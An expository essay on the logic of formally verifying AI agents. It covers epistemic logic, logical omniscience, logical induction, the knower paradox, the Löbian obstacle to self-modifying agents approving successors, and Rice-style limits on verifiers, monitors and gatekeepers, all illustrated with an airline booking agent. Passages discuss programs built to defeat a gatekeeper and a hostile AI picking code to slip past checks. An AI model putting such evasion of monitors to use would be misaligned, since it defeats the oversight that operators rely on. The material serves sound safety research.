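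A rule about knowledge is stricter than a rule about facts. Suppose the actual situation were w₁, where the customer consented, and the agent cancelled without asking. It would satisfy "cancel only if the customer consented" by luck, but it would violate "cancel only if you know that the customer consented".

The example treats "cannot tell apart" as an equivalence relation. That means that every situation is indistinguishable from itself, that the relation works in both directions, and that it carries over chains: if the agent cannot tell w from x or x from y, it cannot tell w from y. All models of this kind obey the same principles, a system that logicians call S5. One standard list has four axioms:

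- Distribution: K(φ → ψ) → (Kφ → Kψ). An agent that knows an implication and its premise also knows the conclusion.
- Truth: Kφ → φ. Whatever the agent knows is true.
- Positive introspection: Kφ → KKφ. If the agent knows something, it knows that it knows it.
- Negative introspection: ¬Kφ → K¬Kφ. If the agent does not know something, it knows that it doesn't.

There is also a rule, called generalisation: if φ is a theorem of the logic, so is Kφ.

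A modeller who dislikes one of the last three axioms can drop it by allowing other relations between situations. Negative introspection is the hardest to accept as a description of people. A clerk who has misread an email may feel certain that the customer consented. The clerk doesn't know that the customer consented, because it is false, but also doesn't know that they don't know it. For belief, logicians usually replace the truth axiom with the weaker requirement that the agent never believes a contradiction. The distribution axiom, however, holds in every model built from possible worlds, whatever relation the modeller picks.

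### Ascribing knowledge from outside

In the example, I simply stipulated which situations the agent can tell apart.

 The computer scientists Ronald Fagin, Joseph Halpern, Yoram Moses and Moshe Vardi replaced such stipulations with a general recipe, the interpreted system, which *Knowledge in Multi-Agent Systems* summarises. At each moment every agent has a local state, which contains all the information about the system that the agent can access. The local states and the state of the environment together make up the global state. A run r is a whole history of global states, and rᵢ(m) stands for agent i's local state at time m of that run. Then:

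Kᵢφ holds at time m of run r if and only if φ holds at every time m′ of every run r′ for which r′ᵢ(m′) = rᵢ(m).

Two moments look the same to an agent if its local state is the same in both. Researchers still use this definition. For example, *Model Checking and Synthesis for Optimal Use of Knowledge in Consensus Protocols* (2025) applies it to protocols that computers use to agree on a decision.

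For a booking agent built on a language model, a natural choice of local state is the text in the model's context: the airline's instructions, the conversation so far and the results of tool calls. The modeller doesn't have to look inside the network. The agent knows that the reservation exists if that exact text occurs only in runs where the reservation exists.

The definition also shows why knowledge matters even to an airline that cares only about outcomes. Suppose the agent's choice of action depends only on its local state, and in every run it cancels only when the customer has consented. If it cancels at one moment, it also cancels at every other moment with the same local state, so the customer has consented at all of them. By the definition, the agent knows that the customer has consented. The agent therefore cancels only when it knows of the consent, so the designer has to make sure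 that the evidence reaches it.

But what the agent knows depends on which runs the modeller includes, so a theorem that the agent knows the customer consented depends largely on the modeller's assumptions about customers. Suppose the customer has typed "yes, cancel it". If the environment model contains only customers who mean what they type, the agent knows that this one consented. If the modeller adds a single run in which a customer types the same words about a different booking, the agent no longer knows this, although nothing about the agent has changed. If the modeller includes every imaginable misunderstanding, the agent knows almost nothing about anyone's wishes.

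The definition also ignores what the agent does with its information, so a program that never reads its input counts as knowing as much as one that studies every line. *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment* points out that the definition ascribes knowledge to a processor regardless of its computing power.

### Knowing everything that follows

Suppose the agent knows φ, and ψ follows logically from φ. Then the axioms lead to Kψ in a few steps:

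1. φ → ψ is a theorem, because ψ follows from φ.
2. K(φ → ψ), by the generalisation rule.
3. K(φ → ψ) → (Kφ → Kψ), by the distribution axiom.
4. Kφ → Kψ, from steps 2 and 3.
5. Kψ, because the agent knows φ.

The same result follows directly from the definition of knowledge. If φ is true in every situation the agent considers possible, so is everything that follows from φ. The agent therefore knows every logical truth and every consequence of what it knows, which is called logical omniscience. The derivation uses neither the truth axiom nor the introspection axioms, so dropping them does not prevent omniscience.

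RSA, a widely used encryption method, is an example. An RSA public key contains a large number N, the product of two secret primes, and anyone who finds the primes can work out the private key. If p × q = N, then p × q = N in every situation the agent considers possible, because arithmetic is the same in all of them. So if knowing something means that it is true in all those situations, anyone who knows the public key also knows the prime factors of N.

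Real people have to search for a large number's prime factors. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) reports that Stephen Weis and the AI model Claude factored a 270-digit challenge number on 19 September 2026. The computation ran on idle graphics processors, according to *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026). In the possible-worlds model, everyone who had read the number already knew its factors. RSA keys of the now standard 2,048 bits remain unbroken, and the monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* estimates that factoring one would be about 35 billion times harder than the record factorization.

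Modelling an agent as omniscient does not invalidate a safety proof that it doesn't know something, as long as the environment model is accurate and the real agent draws only valid conclusions. The real agent then knows no more than its information implies, and the modelled agent knows all of that. So if the modelled agent provably does not know a passenger's passport number, neither does the real one. But a proof that the modelled agent knows something may not hold for the real agent, which may never have worked it out.

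Suppose the airline's rule is "cancel only if you know that the fare rules permit a refund". The agent's context contains the full booking record and all 40 clauses of the fare rules, which together determine whether a refund is permitted. The modelled agent knows everything that follows from its context, so once the lookup returns, "the agent knows that a refund is permitted" is true exactly when a refund is permitted. A real agent that skips the clauses and guesses correctly therefore satisfies the rule. The airline wrote the rule in terms of knowledge to exclude lucky guesses, but under this model the rule still allows them whenever the agent could have deduced the answer.

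The problem is worse if the proof assumes that the agent acts on what it knows. Suppose the model assumes that the agent stops if it knows its next step breaks a rule. Then the agent provably never breaks a rule when the violation is deducible from its context. The real agent breaks such rules whenever it fails to notice the violation. The theorem holds only because the model treats the agent as knowing conclusions it has not reached.

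Omniscience can also make a sound system look bad. An agent that adds up a fee wrongly counts in the model as knowing the correct total, and so as misquoting the fee knowingly. An eavesdropper who has the public key counts as having read every message encrypted with it. The problem also arises in distributed computing. Halpern and Pucella's *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* cites work by Moses and Tuttle in which the knowledge processors need to act optimally can be impossible to compute efficiently unless P = NP, so a practical computer may be unable to follow an instruction to act as soon as it knows something.

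### What the repairs cost

Fagin and Halpern's awareness logic (1988) attaches to each situation a set of formulas that the agent is aware of. The agent knows φ only if φ is in that set and is true in every situation the agent considers possible. This suits cases where the agent lacks a concept. For example, an agent whose instructions never mention the airline's bereavement waiver cannot know whether the waiver applies.

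Modellers often generate the set of formulas the agent is aware of from a vocabulary, so that it includes every formula whose atoms the agent has. Halpern and Pucella note that such a model is no harder to build than an ordinary one. But the agent is still omniscient about everything it can express. If it can express multiplication, for example, it knows the prime factors of any number it can express. To prevent that, the modeller must remove individual formulas by hand, so the model contains only the ignorance that the modeller put in.

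Another repair lets the agent consider impossible worlds, which are situations that break the laws of logic. An impossible world is little more than a list of sentences that count as true there, and the list may contain a contradiction or leave out a tautology. Halpern and Pucella give the example of Alice, who does not know whether a number n is prime. She considers one world in which n is prime and another in which it is not, and she cannot tell which of the two is impossible. This seems close to how a person who does not know the answer would see the question.

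The difficulty is choosing which impossible worlds to include. Halpern and Pucella found that earlier writers had paid little attention to this. They suggest starting from a rough description of the situation, generating every world that fits it, and discarding those that fail some simple test. If Alice cares which of k numbers are prime, the description allows 2ᵏ combinations, and a test with more computing time removes more of them.

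They also apply the procedure to a database of permissions, and it would apply to the airline's policy in the same way. One clause might forbid cancelling a basic fare, while another permits cancelling any flight the airline has rescheduled. A reader who applies each clause mechanically ends up with a world in which cancelling a rescheduled basic fare is both permitted and forbidden, and may not notice the contradiction. This models a hurried reader realistically, but somebody still has to choose the description and the test for this agent.

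In 1994, Halpern, Moses and Vardi proposed algorithmic knowledge, a more computational approach. They give each agent an algorithm that answers "Yes", "No" or "?" when asked about a formula, and the agent explicitly knows φ if the answer for φ is "Yes". *Modeling Adversaries in a Logic for Security Protocol Analysis* reads the operator for explicit knowledge as "agent i can compute fact φ" and also keeps the ordinary knowledge operator K. With both operators, a proof can distinguish between what follows from the agent's information and what the agent can compute.

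Security researchers have a standard algorithm of this kind, from a 1983 paper by Dolev and Yao. Their adversary can split joined messages into parts and decrypt a message if it has the key, but cannot otherwise break the encryption. If it intercepts an encrypted passport number, the algorithm searches for a way to extract the passport number using those rules, and finds none until the adversary also obtains the key. This makes secrecy proofs possible again, but they assume that no real adversary has a better algorithm. That assumption failed on 19 September for an adversary holding the number that Weis factored.

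The modeller can also specify inference rules instead of an algorithm. Pucella's *Deductive Algorithmic Knowledge* shows that for a single agent the resulting logic is no harder to decide than ordinary propositional logic. The hard part is finding rules that match the agent. For a hand-written program with a belief database, the database query serves as the knowledge algorithm. For a language model, the only exact algorithm is the network itself. A developer can avoid that problem by giving the agent a fare calculator as a tool. The agent then counts as knowing that a refund is permitted only if the calculator has run on this booking and returned "yes". The refund rule again refers to events in the log, but it no longer covers anything the agent works out for itself.

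Justification logic, which the logician Sergei Artemov developed from the 1990s on, replaces Kφ with t:φ, read "t is a justification for φ". The distribution axiom becomes

s:(φ → ψ) → (t:φ → (s·t):ψ)

where s·t is the justification that results from applying s to t. Each further conclusion needs a longer justification, so a modeller can limit the agent to justifications below a certain length. This works well for conclusions that need long proofs. It doesn't work for prime factors, because the justification for p × q = N is a single multiplication that a computer checks in an instant. The hard part is finding p, and the length of a justification does not measure how hard it is to find.

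These repairs allow so much freedom that no axiom about knowledge holds in general. Halpern and Pucella restate a theorem that, for any finite list of formulas, awareness, impossible worlds and algorithmic knowledge each have a model in which the agent knows exactly the formulas on the list. An agent can therefore know the conjunction "φ and ψ" without knowing φ. If the modeller requires the agent to consider at least one logically possible world, the agent can no longer know two things that contradict each other.

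Jago (2006), in *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience*, reaches a similar verdict on the philosopher Max Cresswell's approach, arguing that it can avoid its worst consequences only by becoming a theory in which knowledge is a relation to sentences. Defenders of possible worlds usually want to avoid such a theory. Algorithmic knowledge seems the most useful repair for a verifier, because it at least specifies what evidence would show that the model fits the agent, namely that the agent's actual procedure gives the same answers as the model.

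### Degrees of belief

Letting an agent be, say, 70% sure of something does not avoid the problem. A standard Bayesian reasoner, which assigns probabilities to possible situations and updates them on evidence, is logically omniscient too. If A implies B, then B is true in every situation where A is true, so the probability of A cannot exceed that of B.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, everything implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2. A perfect Bayesian must therefore be at least as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, which means completely sure. If the claim is false, the same argument applies to its negation, and the claim gets probability 0. Either way, a perfect Bayesian can't give the sensible answer, about 10%. Likewise, the booking agent, modelled this way, can be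 70% sure that the customer consented, but once it has the fare rules and the booking record, it can only be 0% or 100% sure that they permit a refund.

Halpern and Pucella show that in awareness models, logically equivalent statements still have equal probabilities, even if the agent does not recognise the equivalence. Models with impossible worlds allow the probabilities to differ, but then the only constraint left is that each probability lies between 0 and 1, so an agent could assign 90% to a statement and 90% to its negation.

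The classic argument for obeying the laws of probability is the Dutch book argument, in which a reasoner who breaks them will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that avoiding every such loss is too much to ask of a limited reasoner, because a bookie who knows one logical fact that the reasoner lacks can guarantee one. Only an omniscient reasoner would be safe from every bookie, so they propose protecting the reasoner only against bookies who compute efficiently.

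### Prices that no efficient trader can exploit

Garrabrant and colleagues treat the reasoner's beliefs as prices in a market. A share in a sentence φ pays $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise, and Pₙ(φ) is its price on day n. A price of 70 cents means the reasoner assigns φ a probability of 70%. A deductive process gradually publishes theorems. By day n, for example, it might have published every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.

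Traders decide what to buy and sell based on the prices. A trader is efficiently computable if it can compute its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n. Its orders must also vary continuously with the prices.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the theorem is published on day t, the trader has risked at most 50 cents for each day up to then, and every purchase from that day on brings a certain profit of 50 cents. The trader's profits therefore grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. In general, a trader *exploits* the market if its net worth over time, valued in every way consistent with the theorems published so far, is bounded below but not above. The logical induction criterion is that no efficiently computable trader exploits the market. A reasoner whose prices meet it is a logical inductor.

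Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer can meet the criterion. Their algorithm lists all efficiently computable traders, gives each a budget, and merges them into one trading firm, giving less weight to those further down the list. Each day the algorithm searches for prices at which the firm can gain at most a tiny amount. Such prices always exist, even for sentences that refer to their own price, because the firm's orders vary continuously with prices.

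The criterion alone implies that every price converges. If the price of some sentence kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents forever, a trader could make unlimited profit by buying low and selling high, which the criterion rules out. The criterion also implies that in the limit the prices obey the laws of probability, with theorems at $1 and refutable sentences at $0.

If a program can quickly write down a sequence of theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on, then Pₙ(φₙ), the probability a logical inductor gives φₙ on day n, approaches 1, even if proving the theorems takes far longer. For example, a slow program might output 0, 1 or 2 on every input, though nobody can prove this in general. For large enough n, the inductor is confident by day n that the program will output 0, 1 or 2 on input n, perhaps years before anyone could finish running it. If the digits of π really are hard to predict, the inductor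 also learns to give a probability of about 10% to "the nth digit is a 7" for large n.

This describes limited reasoning much better than omniscience does, but all of these results concern what happens eventually. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that a logical inductor still meets the criterion after its prices are changed on any finite number of days, so its first million days of prices could be random numbers. Even if we prove that the booking agent is a logical inductor, we learn nothing about how sensible its beliefs are today.

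We would like an algorithm that takes a sentence and a margin of error and computes a deadline, after which the sentence's price, if the sentence is provable, stays within that margin of $1. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no such algorithm exists for any logical inductor over a theory that can describe computer programs. If one existed, we could use it to decide whether any sentence φ is provable, which no algorithm can do for such a theory. We would run two searches side by side. One looks for a proof of φ, and succeeds if φ is provable. The other looks for a margin and a day after its deadline on which the price of φ is below $1 by more than that margin. If φ isn't provable, its price settles somewhere below $1, so the second search succeeds once it tries a small enough margin.

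Garrabrant and colleagues write that logical inductors "are not intended for practical use" and describe the running time as abysmal. Their algorithm also has no way to direct its effort towards a particular question, such as whether this customer is owed a refund before the flight leaves. They compare it to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which is uncomputable but whose basic idea of weighting many predictors by their record is common in machine learning. They also suggest that logical inductors could replace omniscient reasoners in theoretical models. This seems fair, since a theorem about all logical inductors at least does not assume that a reasoner can factor N instantly.

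Later work has broadened the idea without removing this limitation. A shorter presentation, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), still calls it a partial solution, and notes that the polynomial time limit on traders is not crucial. A designer could admit only faster, simpler traders, but the inductor would then miss more patterns in exchange for using less computation. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023), Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer extend the approach from beliefs to decisions. Roughly, their agent must test, infinitely often, every efficiently computable hypothesis about how to earn rewards, and follow those that yield the rewards they predict. This too is a condition on an endless series of decisions, so it gives an airline no assurance about the agent's first thousand cancellations.

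## When the agent reasons about itself or about other reasoners

A booking agent that can rewrite its own instructions, or install a newer version of itself, is part of the environment it acts on. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) calls such agents embedded and contrasts them with the agents in traditional models of rational action, who act on their environment from outside and never need to reason about their own parts. To prove anything about an embedded agent's reasoning, a modeller needs a language that can describe that reasoning and that the agent can also reason in. Such a language usually contains sentences that refer to themselves, and these lead to contradictions unless the modeller gives something up.

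### A sentence that the agent cannot know

Suppose the airline adopts the rule "tell the customer only what you know". This rule covers every sentence the agent might produce, whereas the operator K in the epistemic logic described earlier attaches to one particular formula, as in K(exists). The natural way to write the rule is to treat sentences as objects and use a predicate, Knows(x), that is true of the sentences the agent knows. The rule becomes ∀x (Tells(x) → Knows(x)).

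In *A paradox regained*, Kaplan and Montague (1960) found that a few ordinary principles about such a predicate contradict each other. Grim's *Truth, Omniscience, and the Knower* describes their paradox of the knower as a purified form of the surprise examination, the puzzle in which a teacher announces that a test will fall on a day the pupils cannot predict.

Logicians can give every sentence a number, so that a theory of arithmetic can talk about sentences. Then, for any predicate of sentences, there is a sentence that provably amounts to applying the predicate to itself. In particular, there is a sentence G for which arithmetic proves

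G ↔ ¬Knows("G")

In English, G is "the agent does not know this sentence". The paradox needs three principles:

- Truth: Knows("φ") → φ. Whatever the agent knows is true.
- Known truth: the agent knows every instance of the truth principle.
- Closure: if the agent knows φ, and ψ follows from φ by logic and arithmetic, then the agent knows ψ.

The contradiction takes six steps:

1. By the truth principle, Knows("G") → G.
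2. If the agent knew G, then G would be true, and so the agent would not know G. Therefore the agent does not know G.
3. That is exactly what G states, so G is true.
4. Steps 2 and 3 derived G from the sentence in step 1, using only logic and arithmetic.
5. The agent knows the sentence in step 1, by the known-truth principle.
6. So the agent knows G, by closure, which contradicts step 2.

The S5 system from the previous section contains all three principles. A modeller who rewrote it with a knowledge predicate and added arithmetic would get an inconsistent theory. A verifier working in that theory could prove both that the agent never makes a mistake and that it always does.

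If K is an operator, nobody can write G in the ordinary way, because K attaches to formulas and no variable stands for a formula. For the same reason, the airline can't write its rule as one formula. It needs a separate formula for each thing the agent might say, such as "if the agent says the ticket is refundable, then K(refundable)". This works for an agent that picks from 20 prepared statements, but a language model can produce any sentence, so the airline would need infinitely many formulas.

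Grim (1993) argues in *Operators in the paradox of the knower* that merely switching to an operator isn't enough to avoid the paradox, contrary to the standard view. For example, a modeller who wants to talk about sentences in general may add a predicate True(x) alongside the operator K. "K(True(x))" is then a predicate of sentences, which allows self-reference again.

Gorbow (2023), in *A genuinely untyped solution to the knower paradoxes*, gives a consistent theory with a single knowledge predicate that applies even to sentences containing that predicate. The theory also has a truth predicate, and it uses both predicates to express the principle that knowledge requires truth. But by a theorem of Alfred Tarski, no consistent theory of this kind can make "φ is true" equivalent to φ for every sentence φ. A modeller who uses such a theory therefore has to check that the equivalence holds for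 the atoms in the airline's rule. It should hold for "the ticket is refundable", since that sentence doesn't mention knowledge or truth.

### Why an agent cannot vouch for its own proofs

Suppose we replace "the agent knows" with "the agent can prove". Let T be the theory the agent uses for its proofs, which includes basic arithmetic, and let Prov(φ) mean "T proves φ". The contradiction disappears because T does not contain the truth principle for its own proofs. By Löb's theorem, proved by Martin Löb in 1955, T can prove an instance of that principle, Prov(φ) → φ, only if T already proves φ.

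The proof uses a sentence ψ that amounts to "if T proves this sentence, then φ", so that T proves ψ ↔ (Prov(ψ) → φ).

1. If T proves ψ, it can also prove that it does, so it proves Prov(ψ). From ψ and Prov(ψ) together it proves φ.
2. T can formalise step 1, so T proves Prov(ψ) → Prov(φ).
3. Suppose T also proves Prov(φ) → φ. Then T proves Prov(ψ) → φ.
4. That is equivalent to ψ, so T proves ψ, and therefore Prov(ψ).
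5. From steps 3 and 4, T proves φ.

If φ is "0 = 1", then Prov(φ) → φ means that T is consistent. So a consistent T cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, applies Löb's theorem to agents that build other agents. Suppose version 1 of the booking agent takes an action only if T proves that the action is safe. Version 2 follows the same rule but finds proofs faster. Installing version 2 is itself an action, so version 1 needs a proof in T that the installation is safe.

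Version 1 can read version 2's code and prove that version 2 takes an action a only if Prov(a is safe). To conclude that every action version 2 takes is safe, version 1 also needs Prov(a is safe) → (a is safe). By Löb's theorem, T proves this implication only for actions that T already proves safe, so version 1 would have to find a separate safety proof for every action version 2 might take.

If a parent agent could check what its successor would do in every scenario, the upgrade would be pointless. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) point out in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* that such a successor would not be any smarter than its parent. The parent has to reason about the successor in general terms, such as "it reasons as I do, and my reasoning is sound". An agent that uses formal proof can't prove that its own theory is sound, so it can't reach this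 conclusion about a successor that uses the same theory.

The airline's engineers can approve version 2 with a one-line argument if they believe that T proves only truths, an assumption that T itself cannot prove. The obstacle arises when the agent must approve its successors by itself.

### Partial repairs

The simplest repair is to give each successor a weaker theory. Let T₁ be T₀ plus, for each sentence φ, the axiom "if T₀ proves φ, then φ". Define T₂ from T₁ in the same way, and so on. An agent that uses T₁₀₀ can approve a successor that uses T₉₉, which can approve one that uses T₉₈. After 100 upgrades, the agent uses T₀ and can't approve another successor of this kind. Starting at T₁₀₀₀ only postpones the problem, and each new version has fewer axioms than the one before, even though it is supposed to be an improvement.

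Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also describe a parametric construction, which the researcher Benya Fallenstein devised. In one version, the theory has an extra symbol κ that stands for some whole number without specifying which. It also has the following rule for every formula φ: if κ > 0 and the theory proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1) is true. The agent takes an action only if it can prove that the next κ steps will be safe. Suppose version 1 is about to hand over to version 2:

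1. Version 2 will act, one step from now, only on a proof that the κ steps from that point are safe.
2. By the rule, at least κ − 1 steps from that point really are safe.
3. Version 1 checks directly that the current step is safe.
4. Together these make κ safe steps from now, which is what version 1 had to prove.

If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove. Löb's theorem causes no problem because the rule applies only when κ > 0, and the theory cannot prove that κ > 0.

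According to a comment on *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, such an agent never discovers anything about κ, so a later version won't find that κ has run out, and the agent can always build another like itself. But this variant works only for goals that a countdown can express, such as "no wrongful cancellation in the next κ steps". It doesn't work for "the customer will eventually get a refund", which has no deadline. All versions of the agent must also use the same theory, so the agent can't move to a better one.

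Herreshoff found a construction in which successors don't lose strength, but it runs into the procrastination paradox, which shows that too much trust in successors can be as bad as too little. Suppose the agent has to send a refund at some point, and each version can approve a successor that will make sure it goes out. Version 1 proves that version 2 will do this, so it leaves the job to version 2. Version 2 reasons the same way about version 3, and so on, so no version ever sends the refund.

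Another approach replaces proof with probability. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) presents a result by Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has sponsored much of this research.) Although a language can't contain its own truth predicate, they show that it can contain a symbol P for the probabilities that the reasoner assigns to its sentences. These probabilities can satisfy a reflection principle for all rational numbers a and b:

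if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P("φ") < b) = 1

The reasoner is certain of any true statement that places one of its own probabilities strictly between two rational numbers. Suppose a sentence G is equivalent to "my probability for G is less than 1". If P(G) were less than 1, there would be a rational number b between P(G) and 1. The reasoner would be certain that its probability for G is below b, and therefore certain of G, which contradicts the assumption. So P(G) is 1, and the reasoner is certain that its probability for G is below 1 but also that it exceeds 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on. These beliefs are strange but consistent, because the reasoner knows its own probabilities to any finite precision but never exactly.

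*Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* shows that such probabilities should exist but not how to compute them. Logical inductors, described in the previous section, are computable, but they come to trust their own future beliefs only in the limit.

Knowing one's own probabilities also does not make it safe to build a successor. According to Demski, Hsia and Rapoport's *Understanding Trust* (2025), Stuart Armstrong noted in 2013 that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically, but he did not prove that such agents can approve successors like themselves. Soares and Fallenstein report that many of the Gödelian obstacles carry over to early probabilistic logics. Both can be true, because an agent can escape Löb's theorem and still meet a similar problem in its new logic. Demski and colleagues sketch some basic positive results for agents that maximise expected utility.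 The obstacle therefore looks less permanent than it did in 2013, but nobody has a practical agent that can safely approve its own upgrades.

### No verifier for every agent

Other limits apply to anyone verifying agents, even if their own reasoning involves no self-reference. For any computer program M, an engineer can build a booking agent that runs M in the background. If M finishes, the agent cancels a reservation without looking it up. Otherwise, it never cancels anything. This agent obeys the lookup rule if and only if M runs forever. An algorithm that correctly decided for every agent whether it obeys the rule could therefore decide for every program whether it runs forever, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can do that.

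Rice's theorem, from 1953, generalises the argument to any property of what a program computes, as opposed to how its code is written, that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm correctly decides for every program whether it has such a property. But an algorithm can easily check some properties of the code's text, such as whether it contains the word "cancel".

*Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior* (Jilk, 2016) applies the theorem to agents in general. An agent alternates between taking an action and receiving a perception from its environment. A history is the sequence of actions and perceptions so far, and a standard of conduct is a set of histories that count as Good. Jilk requires that the standard rule out some histories and that every Good history can be continued with a Good action. An agent meets the standard if it always continues a Good history with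 a Good action.

The proof is short. Some policy always stays within the standard and some policy does not, so passing is a property that some agents have and others lack. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm decides it for every agent. (This assumes that a computer can carry out at least one of the policies that pass.)

Jilk adds that the theorem does not rule out a proof about a particular agent. For example, it is easy to prove that an agent that never does anything passes, provided that doing nothing is Good. But Jilk worries about the labour, because developers would need a new proof each time they changed the code. If the agent learns, the proof would have to cover everything it might learn from every possible history.

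Jilk's alternative is a "deontological governor", a small program that checks each proposed action against the standard and replaces any that fail. The monitor that He and colleagues use in the airline experiments is similar, but it blocks bad calls instead of replacing them. Engineers can verify a governor once and keep it while the agent behind it changes. But the governor needs a standard that an algorithm can check. If the agent may write successor agents, and the standard permits only successors that always behave well, the governor has to evaluate arbitrary programs, and Rice's theorem applies again. Jilk suggests requiring every successor to use the same governor. That limits which successors the agent can build, and Jilk doubts that an algorithm can always determine whether a sequence of actions installs the governor properly.

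*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) extends this argument to self-modification. It represents an upgrade as a computable operation that turns one program into another, and proves that no algorithm can determine in general whether a safe program will remain safe after the upgrade. The paper also argues that appointing a second AI as supervisor doesn't help, because a supervisor able to audit a general system must itself be general, and so needs auditing too.

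According to the paper, one fixed system at one moment may be verifiable, but lasting certification is possible only for systems that have stopped changing their behaviour. This conclusion is stronger than Rice's theorem justifies. A booking agent could learn better replies to customers every day while a fixed, verified governor sits between it and the cancellation tool. The agent's behaviour would keep changing, but the proof that it never cancels without a lookup would remain valid as long as nothing could alter the governor.

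### Accurate, trusted and as good as a person

The verifier might itself be an AI that can decline to answer. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, which they revised for publication in 2026, prove that this option has a price. They consider a system A that reads a program and answers "well-behaved", meaning that the program stops on every input, "not well-behaved" or "don't know". They define three properties:

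- A is *accurate* if every answer it gives, other than "don't know", is correct.
- A is *trusted* by a group of people if they assume that it is accurate.
- A is a *human-level reasoner* if, whenever a person has a provably correct solution to an instance of the task, A has at least some chance of solving that instance.

No system has all three properties. In the simplest case, A is deterministic and always finishes. We can write a program that runs A on the program's own code, loops forever if A answers "well-behaved", and otherwise stops. If A answered "well-behaved", the program would loop and A would be wrong. An accurate A therefore never gives that answer, so the program always stops. Anyone who trusts A to be accurate can follow this argument and conclude that the program is well-behaved, but A cannot give that answer. A longer version of the proof covers systems that are randomised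 or may fail to finish.

The result also applies to safety checks, where the question is whether a program ever enters a harmful state. Allowing some error doesn't help much. Suppose A always finishes and its probabilities need only be within 0.25 of the true ones. There is still a program that provably stops with probability at least 0.99 and about which A always abstains.

Retraining A to handle its troublesome program produces a new system, A′, with a troublesome program of its own.

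People outperform A here only because they can assume that A is accurate. In the Löbian case, the engineer could add this same assumption but the agent could not. If people are wrong to trust A, their argument about the program fails.

The theorem therefore concerns the difference between a verifier and whoever trusts it, and implies little about differences between machines and people. We could write a program that sends its code to an engineer called Alice, loops forever if she replies "well-behaved", and stops if she gives any other reply or doesn't reply in time. Alice can't correctly reply "well-behaved", but an AI that trusts her to be correct can work out that the program stops. Panigrahy and Sharan likewise say they are not arguing that human reasoning is strictly superior. They distinguish their result from the contested arguments of John Lucas and Roger Penrose that Gödel's theorem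 shows no machine can match the human mind.

Their definition of a human-level reasoner is also very demanding. A system that outperformed every engineer on every program anyone uses would still not meet the definition, because of one program written to defeat that system.

### Safe programs that no rulebook certifies

In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) studies a gatekeeper that must decide from the code whether an AI's programs may run. The theorem depends on three assumptions. First, the programs are deterministic and written in a language that can express any computation, with no limit on time or memory. Second, the rules concern only a program's observable behavior. Third, every verdict must come with a certificate, a finite piece of evidence that a machine can check in finite time, although finding it may take forever.

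Pérez-Acle considers three requirements separately. *Safety* means that the program never performs a forbidden operation. *Confidentiality* means that it publishes the same output whichever of two secrets it receives. *Response* means that it eventually answers every request. For each requirement, the theorem shows whether a rulebook can certify exactly the programs that comply, or exactly those that don't:

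| Requirement | Can a rulebook certify every violation? | Can a rulebook certify every compliant program? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Yes | No |
| Confidentiality | No | No |
| Response | No | No |

To certify that a program violates a safety property, it is enough to give the number of steps after which it performs the forbidden operation. There is no such certificate for compliance in general, because the program might always perform that operation at the next step. To confirm a leak, the gatekeeper may have to tell whether an output has stopped or is just slow. No finite record can show that a program answers every one of infinitely many requests.

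The paper gives an example of an ordinary-looking program that is hard to certify. The program goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. It is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true. It passes any feasible test, but certifying it as safe would mean proving the conjecture.

Every sound rulebook also fails to certify some safe program about as long as the rulebook itself. The program searches the rulebook for a certificate of its own safety and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one. A sound rulebook can't contain such a certificate, so the search never ends and the program is safe.

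This program is a counterexample to Tegmark and Omohundro's claim, discussed earlier, that if a safety property has no proof, then some possible behaviour violates it. If the certificates are proofs in a sound theory, the self-searching program has no safety proof, yet it never misbehaves on any computer. Gödel's completeness theorem implies that the program misbehaves in some mathematical structure, but only after an infinitely large "number" of steps. No real run gets that far, so a superintelligence could not exploit it. A missing proof is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't show that an attack exists.

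Real computers are finite, and a time limit makes all three requirements decidable, because the gatekeeper can run the program until the limit. But Pérez-Acle proves that no gatekeeper that is always right can be much faster than that in the worst case. A program can run the gatekeeper on the program's own code and then do the opposite of what the gatekeeper predicts, so any prediction that arrives early enough for the program to act on it is wrong.

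Such programs seem to be rare unless somebody writes them on purpose. Of 2.2 million randomly generated programs, only 1.6% were unsafe. Running each program for eight steps missed 30.2% of the unsafe programs with 24 instructions, the longest tested, but running each for 128 steps missed none of any length. But random programs are not much like the code a language model writes, and a hostile AI would not choose its programs at random. The experiment mainly shows that the theorem shouldn't worry anyone checking code that nobody designed to get past the check.

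### Designing agents that can be verified

Steve Omohundro replies to arguments from the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a program ever stops. He says that nobody has to verify general software, because engineers can design their systems to be verifiable.

This fully answers the objection that Rice's theorem and Jilk's version of it rule out verifying a chosen agent. Those results show that no single procedure can verify every agent, but the airline needs a proof about only one. He and his colleagues already follow Omohundro's advice by making the language model write its plan in a form that suits their verifier.

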